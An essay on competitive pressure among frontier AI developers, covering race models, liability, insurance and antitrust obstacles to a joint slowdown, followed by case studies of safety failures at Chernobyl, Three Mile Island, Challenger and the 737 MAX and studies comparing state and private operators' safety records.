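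This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model knowledge of rivals makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because of whether companies can respond to each other. A team that makes one irreversible choice can use information about its rival only to decide how much safety to give up, while firms that keep watching each other can reward restraint and respond when a rival speeds up. Today's developers are closer to the second situation, but the first could return if one company neared a decisive lead and its rivals had no time to react.

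Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are less hopeful that danger will stop a race. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and both speed and risk increase with the number of firms. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though the average value of success to them has become negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

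The number of firms also determines whether extra resources improve safety. Extra resources always bring powerful AI sooner, but in a market with few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm has more to spend on precautions. One finding is that a firm can gain by credibly committing to a slower pace, since its rivals should then slow down too. In Gan's model, however, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small enough, they speed up when a firm slows down slightly.

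Competitive pressure gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone lets each company be more careful without falling behind its competitors, so an executive can sincerely want the industry to slow down while telling staff to go faster.

### What rewards care?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield discuss how markets, liability law and regulation can push companies towards safety, and how competition can weaken that push. Their analysis suggests judging each incentive by whether the company would suffer consequences for the harm, and soon enough to change its decision.

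Customers push developers to prevent harm when it falls on them and they can see it. A bank whose AI model leaks account details will look for another supplier, so developers have good commercial reasons to prevent leaks. Customers put much less pressure on developers to prevent rare disasters or harm to strangers. Few of them can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and a customer who never asks for such help gains little from a safeguard against it.

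Liability should fill this gap by making companies pay for harm to strangers. In Gan's main scenario, making each lab take into account all the danger its research adds would cut the risk from 75% to 33%, even with the contest unchanged. But no company can pay more than it owns. A firm with $10 billion that might cause $100 billion of damage has little financial reason to worry about the last $90 billion. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Courts also act only after the harm is done, which is too late for a catastrophe that nobody recovers from.

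Insurance can make companies bear some of that cost earlier, because an insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that insurers can help most with catastrophic harm to outsiders, where ordinary market pressure is weakest. Insurance can also make companies less careful, since somebody else pays for the damage, and insurers have sometimes set prices too low to win business or encouraged box-ticking. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, concludes that AI insurance is unlikely to develop well unless governments require it. He favours a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, that would cover a few large companies against catastrophe.

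Skilled staff are scarce, which gives them some power over their employers. Jan Leike, who led work at OpenAI on keeping advanced AI under control, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) discusses Leike's complaint alongside that of another departing OpenAI researcher, who thought that rivals cutting corners would pressure even a responsible lab to speed up. Resignations can embarrass a company and deprive it of expertise, but they also remove the people most likely to object next time. Staff pressure works best when it comes before a release and managers fear losing many people at once.

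Companies have a reputational reason to be careful when the public can tell them apart, but after a serious accident the public may not distinguish between them. Trout compares the possible effect to that of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, because one company's failure could damage the whole industry's reputation. A careless company would then bear only part of that damage, just as it bears only part of the physical danger.

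Fear of regulation can make companies more careful in advance, either to avoid a penalty or to persuade lawmakers that no new law is necessary. The effect depends on whether companies believe that a rule is coming and that someone will enforce it. Fear of regulation does little if officials are racing too and treat a slow release as a national loss.

These incentives work well for ordinary faults that customers notice and courts can assess damages for. They are weakest for catastrophe, the danger the race models describe. A company could therefore be sincerely careful about privacy and reliability while still taking too much risk with its most capable models.

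### Why can't companies just agree to slow down?

Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust each other, gain from being careful together, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and expect to suffer if everyone races. An open agreement with outside inspection could improve most of these conditions, but it could also break the law in the United States.

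The Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves, and judge most others by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint pause is a hard case, according to Felstead. It may be the most useful safety measure companies could take, but a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the things the Act exists to prevent.

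The law treats a company that slows down alone differently from companies that agree to slow down together. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a careful rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. Felstead thinks a court might regard a promise only to stop competing as OpenAI's own decision. But helping the rival would require the rival's consent, which could turn the promise into an illegal agreement.

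Many kinds of cooperation are probably lawful, including joint safety tests and sharing information about incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if they fear an expensive antitrust case. In December 2024, federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which made it less clear what the law allows.

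The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees joint research projects the rule of reason and limits damages to a plaintiff's actual losses, where antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim three times as much. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it offers little help with a pause. Felstead proposes that Congress allow temporary limits when companies find a specific danger, under a process that outsiders can review. Companies could also ask the Justice Department for its opinion of a plan before they carry it out.

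A joint slowdown carries legal risk. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four in California, arguing that the companies had made an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable.

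The plaintiffs also cite a statement that employees of several leading labs signed in July, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs argue that the statement helps show coordination was already taking shape. It is also some of the most direct evidence that the pressure described in race models exists, because the signers work under that pressure, but it doesn't show how much safety work they gave up.

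The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. They must show that the executives reached an agreement. The executives' public support for the same essay is weaker evidence of an agreement than a shared plan with dates and limits would be. But even a weak case can discourage companies from negotiating such a plan.

The law has good reason to be suspicious, because an agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies' profits and keep out newcomers. Critics of the proposed slowdown raised this objection. Gan thinks his results support treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. But his model doesn't include prices, so it can't show that an exemption would be harmless to customers. A legal pause among American companies would also leave their Chinese competitors free to continue.

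Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Without a waiver or a new law, the legally safest way for a company to slow down is to do it alone. In Gan's main scenario, that achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

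## What did past accidents show about state programmes and private firms?

Investigators have studied a few technological disasters closely enough to establish who pressed for speed, who knew of the danger and who could have stopped the work. Four of these allow two comparisons between state programmes and private firms. The first is between the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl, a Soviet state plant, and Three Mile Island, a private American one. The second is between the space shuttle *Challenger*, which belonged to a government agency, and the Boeing 737 MAX, which was built by a company racing a rival.

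People study these cases because they ended in accidents, so the cases can't show how often either system fails. Estimating that would require comparing many operators, including those that never had an accident.

### Chernobyl and Three Mile Island

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its backup power supply. About 30 people died within months, and estimates of later deaths range from a few thousand to 200,000. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design with two dangerous features. When cooling water in the core turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up and make still more steam. The control rods, which operators lower into the core to slow the reaction, also had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. Lowering a fully raised rod first replaced water at the bottom of the core with graphite, which briefly strengthened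 the reaction there. An emergency shutdown could therefore make matters worse at first. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a reassessment by the advisory group that coined "safety culture", concludes that this effect was probably decisive, although nobody knows for certain what started the surge in power.

The Chernobyl plant was under pressure to meet a production plan even though it had no competitor. In July 1986 Boris Shcherbina, who led the government inquiry, reported to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. According to the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), a translated record of the meeting, he said that the plant's director received double pay for meeting his electricity quota and that other employees' pay also depended on output. The energy ministry's governing board had not discussed nuclear safety since 1983,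 and the plant had 104 emergency shutdowns in five years.

The demand for electricity also affected the test itself. In *How it was*, Dyatlov (1991) recalls that the grid controller stopped the plant from reducing power on schedule because another power station was late starting up. This delayed the test until night, and the operators believed they would have to wait a year for another chance. Dyatlov supervised the test and went to prison for his part in the accident, so he had reason to blame others. He attributed the explosion entirely to the reactor's design. The IAEA group agreed that the design deserved more of the blame than it had first thought, but still judged the operators' decisions badly mistaken, especially changing the test on the spot when the reactor did not reach the planned power.

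Soviet engineers had known about the rods since tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about the fault and promised to correct it, but never did, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. But the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused a similar accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975. After that accident, officials required operators to shut down an RBMK if the control rods left in the core had less effect than 15 standard rods. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the reactor's documents did not explain that, below this limit, the emergency system could raise the reactor's power instead of shutting it down. Operators thought the rule was meant to keep power even across the core. The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told the Politburo that he had not known the reason for the rule either.

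At Chernobyl, nobody outside the project was in a position to stop it. Three years before the accident, officials had formed the nuclear inspectorate from a unit of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the secretive ministry responsible for both the reactor's design and the country's nuclear weapons. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) records an inspectorate official admitting that the agency had never gone back to examine the design's flaws. When asked whether he had known that the reactor was unreliable, a deputy energy minister answered, "Yes but you will not find it in the papers." The plant never sent the test plan to the inspectorate for approval.

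Private utilities owned the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and one of them, Metropolitan Edison, ran it. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been signalled to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The accident released little radiation because a strong containment building surrounded the reactor. At Chernobyl, by contrast, the space around the core could withstand the failure of only about two of its many fuel channels at once.

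Competition did little to cause the Three Mile Island accident, since Metropolitan Edison was a local monopoly. But the designer's knowledge of the danger did not reach the operator, much as happened in the Soviet Union. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. During one of these failures, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, operators made the same mistake as at Three Mile Island. More than a year before the accident, an engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that such an event at full power could damage the core, but the company did not pass the warning to its customers.

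The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant, according to GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations. The operators' training met the NRC's standards, but investigators found those standards shallow, according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. The NRC proposed fining the utility $155,000, the most the law allowed. The clean-up cost about $1 billion, which gave other utilities a far stronger reason to be careful than the fine did.

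The public learned the truth about the two accidents at very different speeds. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported seven months after Three Mile Island. But engineers did not see the damaged core until 1982, when they lowered a camera into it. In 1984, Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge, and no contest to six others, over faulty leak tests before the accident.

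Soviet leaders knew much more about the causes of the Chernobyl accident than they told the world. Savranskaya (2020) points out in *Top Secret Chernobyl* that the Politburo learned in July 1986 that the reactor's design was at fault as well as the staff. Shcherbina's report described how the control rods could strengthen the reaction as they entered the core. At an international meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts conceded that steam could accelerate the reaction, but they put most of the blame on the operators and did not reveal the fault in the rods. Western analysts identified the rod fault independently, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. The IAEA group did not correct its account until 1992.

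### *Challenger* and the 737 MAX

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. NASA had no rival that would fly the mission if it delayed, but it competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to sell satellite launches, and Congress and the White House had encouraged it to fly often and cheaply. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described "unrelenting pressure" from an accelerating flight schedule.

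The *Challenger* accident began at a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, where rubber O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the faulty design, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk, as the commission put it. More than half of the shuttle missions from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, *Challenger*'s last, had gas leaks or erosion at these seals.

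Senior officials missed the warning because managers below them had handled it through paperwork. After a seal was seriously damaged on a 1985 flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre, placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the written reviews for Challenger's last flight did not mention the problem.

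The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F (about 12°C). The forecast for launch time was around 26°F. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers reversed it to satisfy a major customer. Stanley Reinartz, a project manager at Marshall, decided not to tell his superiors about the dispute. The commission thought it highly unlikely that his superiors would have launched if they had known all the facts.

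Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to that evening's conference or gave them a place on the team that managed the countdown. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency. On his staff of 20, one person spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. NASA had also reduced its reporting requirements in 1983, so managers above Marshall stopped receiving the centre's reports of safety problems.

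Boeing's trouble began in 2010, when Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet, and airlines quickly ordered it. Boeing responded by putting larger engines on the 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Barkett and colleagues explain that this also let Boeing certify the resulting 737 MAX as a variant of an existing aircraft, sparing airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed such training, so it had a direct financial reason to make the MAX seem familiar.

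The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software, MCAS, that could push the nose down when the aircraft pitched up too steeply. Boeing first intended MCAS to act only in rare conditions, but later gave it more power while letting it rely on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could set it off. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the aircraft was vulnerable to that failure. Kroll and colleagues note that Boeing pointed to the system's good record on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS forced two aircraft into fatal dives, killing 346 people.

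The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) failed even though it was separate from Boeing and had the power to refuse certification. It relied on Boeing employees to carry out much of the safety analysis. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing staff who did this work, 39% of respondents said they had encountered potential undue pressure. When FAA engineers raised concerns, their managers sometimes overruled them. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

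In both cases, people who understood the danger worked for organisations that had already made commitments to customers, and the people who could have stopped the work heard a reassuring account. The main difference is that the pressure on NASA came largely from political promises about what the shuttle could do, while Boeing was under pressure because it was losing orders to Airbus. Keeping out commercial rivals would not have been enough to remove the pressure on NASA.

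The government agency's failings came to light faster. Within about a month of the *Challenger* accident, witnesses had testified publicly to the commission for three days about warnings that NASA had ignored, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The commission published its findings in June, less than five months after the accident. Thiokol reassigned Allan McDonald, an engineer who had opposed the launch and told investigators so, but restored his position after members of Congress threatened its contracts.

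Boeing did not tell most pilots that MCAS existed until after the first crash. A congressional committee published its full findings in September 2020, almost two years after that crash. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about the system, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

### When a state regulates its own project

The US Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest from the start of civilian nuclear power. Congress created the commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission both to encourage the industry and to protect the public from it. The commission later separated its regulatory staff from the staff who promoted reactors, but the same five commissioners remained in charge of both.

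In 1956, a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's panel of safety experts advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could operate there safely. The commissioners approved construction anyway and initially refused to publish the advice. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the panel to publish its reports on reactor applications. In 1966, part of the reactor's fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

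The commission also kept bad news about possible accidents from the public. In the mid-1960s it asked scientists to update an earlier estimate of what the worst reactor accident could do. Their work suggested that such an accident near a city might kill up to 45,000 people. The commission did not release these findings until 1973. The findings described an extreme case and gave no reliable estimate of its probability, so officials had some reason to fear that the public would misread them. But those officials were also trying to persuade the public to accept reactors, so they could not judge neutrally what people should know.

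By then the commission was losing credibility on a more immediate question, whether emergency cooling water would reach a reactor's core after a pipe broke. Small-scale tests in Idaho had raised doubts, and at public hearings in 1972 and 1973, scientists from the commission's own laboratories said they shared them. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The new NRC took over regulation, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over research and promotion.

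This case shows why self-regulation is especially risky for a state. A company that regulates itself still faces courts, insurers and a government that can overrule it. When a state agency runs or promotes a project and also judges its safety, an official who finds a serious fault must report it to people whose success depends on the project. The agency may also be able to classify the evidence. The Soviet inspectorate had much the same problem, and Soviet newspapers and courts were not independent either.

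Separating the two roles was necessary but did not solve every problem. The NRC was only four years old during the Three Mile Island accident and had inherited many of the old commission's staff and assumptions. The Energy Department continued to regulate its own weapons plants, including the N Reactor in Washington state, which used graphite and had no full containment building. The reactor came under new scrutiny after Chernobyl, and the department shut it down in January 1987 for safety improvements and never restarted it. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to review the safety of the department's nuclear weapons facilities, but the board could only make recommendations.

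### Why the US Navy's reactors did better

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from the late 1940s until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he was responsible for building naval reactors and for much of their safety. The Navy reports that none of its ships has ever had a reactor accident, even though this arrangement looks like a smaller version of the commission's own conflict of interest.

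Much of the explanation is probably that Rickover's office remained responsible for a reactor from its design until the Navy scrapped it. His engineers had to deal with any problems their decisions caused, whereas Soviet designers could leave a known fault to the operators. Rickover himself stayed in charge for more than three decades, long enough to face the consequences of his early choices.

He also made sure that bad news reached him. His representatives at shipyards and contractors' factories reported to his office without going through local managers, and captains wrote to him directly about problems with their reactors. He personally interviewed the officers who applied to join. Those he accepted studied theory for about six months and then trained for another six on a working reactor on land. Teams of examiners came aboard ships to test the crews, and a crew that failed could not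 continue normal operations until it had corrected its faults.

The hazard externality was also smaller, because an accident would have hurt the programme itself far more than a typical factory accident hurts the factory's owner. A submarine's crew sleeps within metres of its reactor, and the Navy needs foreign governments to let its ships into their harbours.

State ownership cannot explain this record, because the Soviet navy was also state-owned and did much worse. Crew members died of radiation exposure after trying to repair a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961. Another reactor accident killed sailors on K-27 in 1968, and an explosion during refuelling killed ten people on K-431 in 1985. Chernyaev recorded the defence minister telling the Politburo meeting on Chernobyl that an inspection had found "a bad situation with radiation on submarines". Both navies were in an arms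 race. The Soviet Union was trying to catch up, which may have pushed it to take greater risks, but the two programmes also had very different habits of training, inspection and reporting.

The American record is limited as evidence because the Navy compiles it and much of the underlying information is secret. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought that a pipe had probably burst and that the reactor then shut down, leaving the boat without enough power to reach the surface. Although this was not a reactor accident, a safe reactor shutdown can still leave a submarine's crew in danger.

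Rickover's methods also depended heavily on Rickover himself, whom few people could overrule. Critics complained that he was slow to adopt new designs, and in 1985 the Navy secretary censured him for accepting gifts from a contractor. But his successors have maintained the programme's safety record, which suggests that the system mattered more than his personality. President Reagan preserved that system in a 1982 executive order that gave the programme's director an eight-year term.

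### How private utilities policed one another

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended stricter government rules but warned that meeting them would not guarantee safety. It told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. Its first chief, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. He brought many of Rickover's methods with him.

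INPO has no legal power to close a plant. Its system works through other managers' opinions and money:

1. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities spends around two weeks at a plant, watching how its staff work.
2. INPO grades the plant and presents the results to the utility's chief executive.
3. Chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare with those of their peers.
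4. The industry's insurance company takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

Utilities accepted this because, as the political scientist Joseph Rees put it, they were "hostages of each other". Another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant in the country. Utilities were also unusually free to share improvements, such as better ways of maintaining pumps, because most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers.

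The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strength and weakness of peer pressure. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was the problem, and the company's two top executives left within months. INPO's criticism was more specific than the regulator's, but the company did not respond adequately until the government ordered the shutdown.

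The industry's performance improved over the following two decades. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The system still missed some problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the relief valve had stuck in 1977, found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection.

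AI companies share the utilities' fear that one company's accident could damage all of them. But they compete directly for customers, and much of the information an inspector would need is commercially valuable. A frontier AI version of INPO would probably need inspectors who do not work for a rival, and a regulator that could act when a company ignored the inspectors.

### What differed between the systems

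In all four accidents, someone had recognised the danger beforehand, but the warning was not passed on from one organisation or level of management to another. This happened under both state and private ownership. The cases differ more in how quickly the truth became public.

| Accident | Who ran the project? | What was the earlier warning? | When did the public learn the main facts? | Who brought them out? |
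|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | A private utility | The same type of valve failure in Ohio in 1977 | Within 7 months | A presidential commission |
| *Challenger* | A government agency | Seal damage on many earlier flights | Within 5 months | Engineers, reporters and a presidential commission |
| Chernobyl | A Soviet ministry | The rod fault found in 1983 | Over about 6 years | Foreign analysts, then Soviet and international experts |
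| 737 MAX | A listed company | An engineer's question in 2015 about relying on one sensor | Over about 2 years from the first crash | Crash investigators, reporters and Congress |

The fastest and slowest disclosures both concerned government projects. NASA could not stop a presidential commission from questioning its contractor's engineers in public, while the Soviet authorities controlled the inquiry, the press and the courts. This suggests that independent investigators matter more than who owns the project. The comparison can't settle this, since three of the four inquiries took place mainly in the United States, and the Atomic Energy Commission, an American agency, also kept an unwelcome finding from the public for years.

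Different people forced reform in each case. After Three Mile Island, the pressure came from new NRC rules and the utilities' fear for their own future. After *Challenger*, the president and Congress grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years. China's aviation regulator was the first to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash. Other countries soon followed, and the FAA grounded it two days after China did. Outside authorities can therefore correct a captured regulator if they have some power of their own over the product.

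Central control had one advantage after Chernobyl. Once Soviet leaders accepted that the design was dangerous, they could order changes at every RBMK reactor. By July 1986, Shcherbina could list plans to keep more control rods in the core, add material that absorbs neutrons and use more highly enriched fuel, although these changes would make the reactors less economical. The leaders could have ordered such changes in 1983, but the people who knew about the fault had little reason to tell them, and nobody independent told them.

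Reforms in public programmes can also fade. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts, and investigators found that NASA's organisation had again contributed to the loss. Of these programmes, only Rickover's adopted its strictest habits before a reactor disaster forced it to.

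## Within one industry, are state-owned or private operators safer?

Studies that compare state-owned and private operators in the same industry don't consistently find either type safer. These studies include operators that never had a disaster, but researchers can't assign owners at random. They have to find operators that changed owners, or public and private operators that already do similar work under the same rules.

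### Nuclear plants and railways that changed hands

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, but the new owners had to sell at market prices, and some policymakers feared they would cut safety to raise profits. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used difference-in-differences, comparing changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those the utilities kept, to remove trends that affected all reactors alike.

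Safety seemed to improve at the reactors that changed owners. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events", which are mostly unplanned emergency shutdowns, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman suggests that the new owners had more to lose from an outage. A nuclear reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so in a competitive market each day offline costs its owner a lot of profit. She adds that this incentive depends on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, and that it may not work at a plant about to close permanently.

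The improvement may be much smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems with the data and methods in this research and found a much weaker effect on initiating events. When they left out 2008 and 2009, they could no longer distinguish the effect from chance. There is therefore no evidence here that competition made American reactors more dangerous, and only weak evidence that it made them safer. These findings are also more relevant to competition than to state ownership, because most of the utilities that sold reactors were already private.

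British railways provide a more direct test. From April 1994, the government split the state-owned British Rail into about 100 organisations and privatised them. In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, Evans (2007) took records of almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003, projected British Rail's earlier trends forward, and compared the projections with what happened. He needed the projections because the railway was already getting safer, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted that trend as an effect of privatisation. Evans later estimated that collisions, derailments and overruns per train-kilometre fall by 7.4% a year in the long run, which halves the rate every nine years.

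Every class of accident was less common after privatisation than the old trend predicted. BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007) reported Evans's estimate that about 150 people probably survived who would otherwise have died. However, more people died in collisions and derailments than the trend predicted, because of one crash, at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, which killed 31. The rail analyst Christian Wolmar objected that privatisation contributed to crashes, including one at Hatfield in 2000, where four people died when a cracked rail broke under an express train. Both men could be right, since breaking up the railway may have caused a particular crash even as the total number of accidents fell.

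Evans could not observe how safe the railway would have been if British Rail had been kept, so his result assumes that the pre-privatisation trend would have continued at the same pace. He concluded only that there was no evidence that privatisation made the railway less safe. In a wider review covering Australia, North America, Japan and Europe, he found few relevant studies and again no evidence that restructuring had harmed safety.

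### Do regulators go easier on public bodies?

When a public body breaks a safety rule, another part of government has to punish it. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) tests whether this affects behaviour under two American laws. It follows 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Its regressions control for size, state, year and local poverty.

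| Type of violation | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | About 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent breach of the Clean Air Act | About 20% more likely |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | About 14% more violations |
| Failure to test drinking water or report results properly | About 29% more violations |

About 5% of the power plants and hospitals were serious violators in a given year, so the 20% gap amounts to only about one percentage point. The gap in testing and reporting is larger and is better evidence about management. A utility may deliver unsafe water because its river is dirty, but if it fails to take samples, its managers are usually at fault.

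Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to politics. A private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to ask elected officials for money or higher charges. Regulators also have less leverage over public bodies, because a fine falls on the taxpayers they are meant to protect and nobody can close a town's only water supply. In their study, public power plants and hospitals that broke the air rules were about 20% less likely than private ones to be fined. Public bodies also received other penalties slightly less often, but those differences could be due to chance.

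A facility can break a rule without having an accident, and public facilities may work under harder conditions that the statistics don't capture. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air study from power plants and hospitals to all large polluters, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. Wallsten and Kosec's earlier study of drinking water concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its figures support their view.

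The US Energy Department's nuclear sites are a more extreme example. In *Regulating Government*, Davies and Probst called them the worst hazardous waste problem in the country. They also found that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act, but warned that poor data made a full comparison difficult.

### Who kept Chinese coal miners safe?

In Chinese coal mining, state-owned operators appear safer. Official figures for 2005 show about one death per million tonnes of coal at the largest state mines, and more than five at mines run by townships and villages. The Chinese news site Jiemian reports that the country still had about 14,000 small mines in 2008, with eight times the fatalities of larger ones.

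But the safest state mines were also the largest and best equipped. A mine with modern machinery needs fewer workers per tonne, so it has fewer deaths per tonne even if each worker faces the same risk. Local governments owned many of the small mines and shared in the profits of others, so the comparison is partly between two levels of the state.

Shanxi, China's largest coal-producing province, tried to make mining safer by merging private mines into larger, mostly state-owned companies. It closed about 1,500 of its more than 2,600 shafts, and by 2010 it had cut the number of producers from 2,200 to 130. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour-rights group, accepted that the province sincerely wanted safer mines but thought it a mistake to rely on nationalisation alone. It saw collusion between officials and businesses as a basic cause of the accidents, and a change of ownership would not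 necessarily end that collusion.

After a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan County in 2001, local officials colluded with the mine's owner to hide the accident. The head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan (about $410,000) in bribes over the previous two years, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry*.

Mines that stayed state-owned provide better evidence about collusion, because ownership can't explain changes in their safety. In March 1998, the central government transferred management of its most important state mines to provincial governments. In February 2001, it put safety supervision back under central control through a new national agency. Jia and Nie (2017) found in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* that death rates rose when the provinces were in charge.

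The 2011 draft of Jia and Nie's study, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, used provincial data from 1995 to 2005 and looked at the vice-governors responsible for industrial safety. During the years of provincial control, the death rate was about twice as high where the vice-governor was a native of the province. They reasoned that a native would have more local contacts and could collude with mine managers more easily. Death rates were lower in provinces that published more newspapers per person, though Jia and Nie considered this result preliminary.

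All the provinces gained control at the same time, so the overall rise in deaths could have had another national cause, such as the fall in coal prices in the late 1990s. The comparison between native and outside officials avoids this problem, but the officials were not assigned at random. Jia and Nie found no sign that natives tended to be appointed where mines were already more dangerous.

A company's political connections seem to have a similar effect. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied listed Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013, a sample of 1,475 company-years and 1,332 deaths. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or a provincial or national official of at least that rank.

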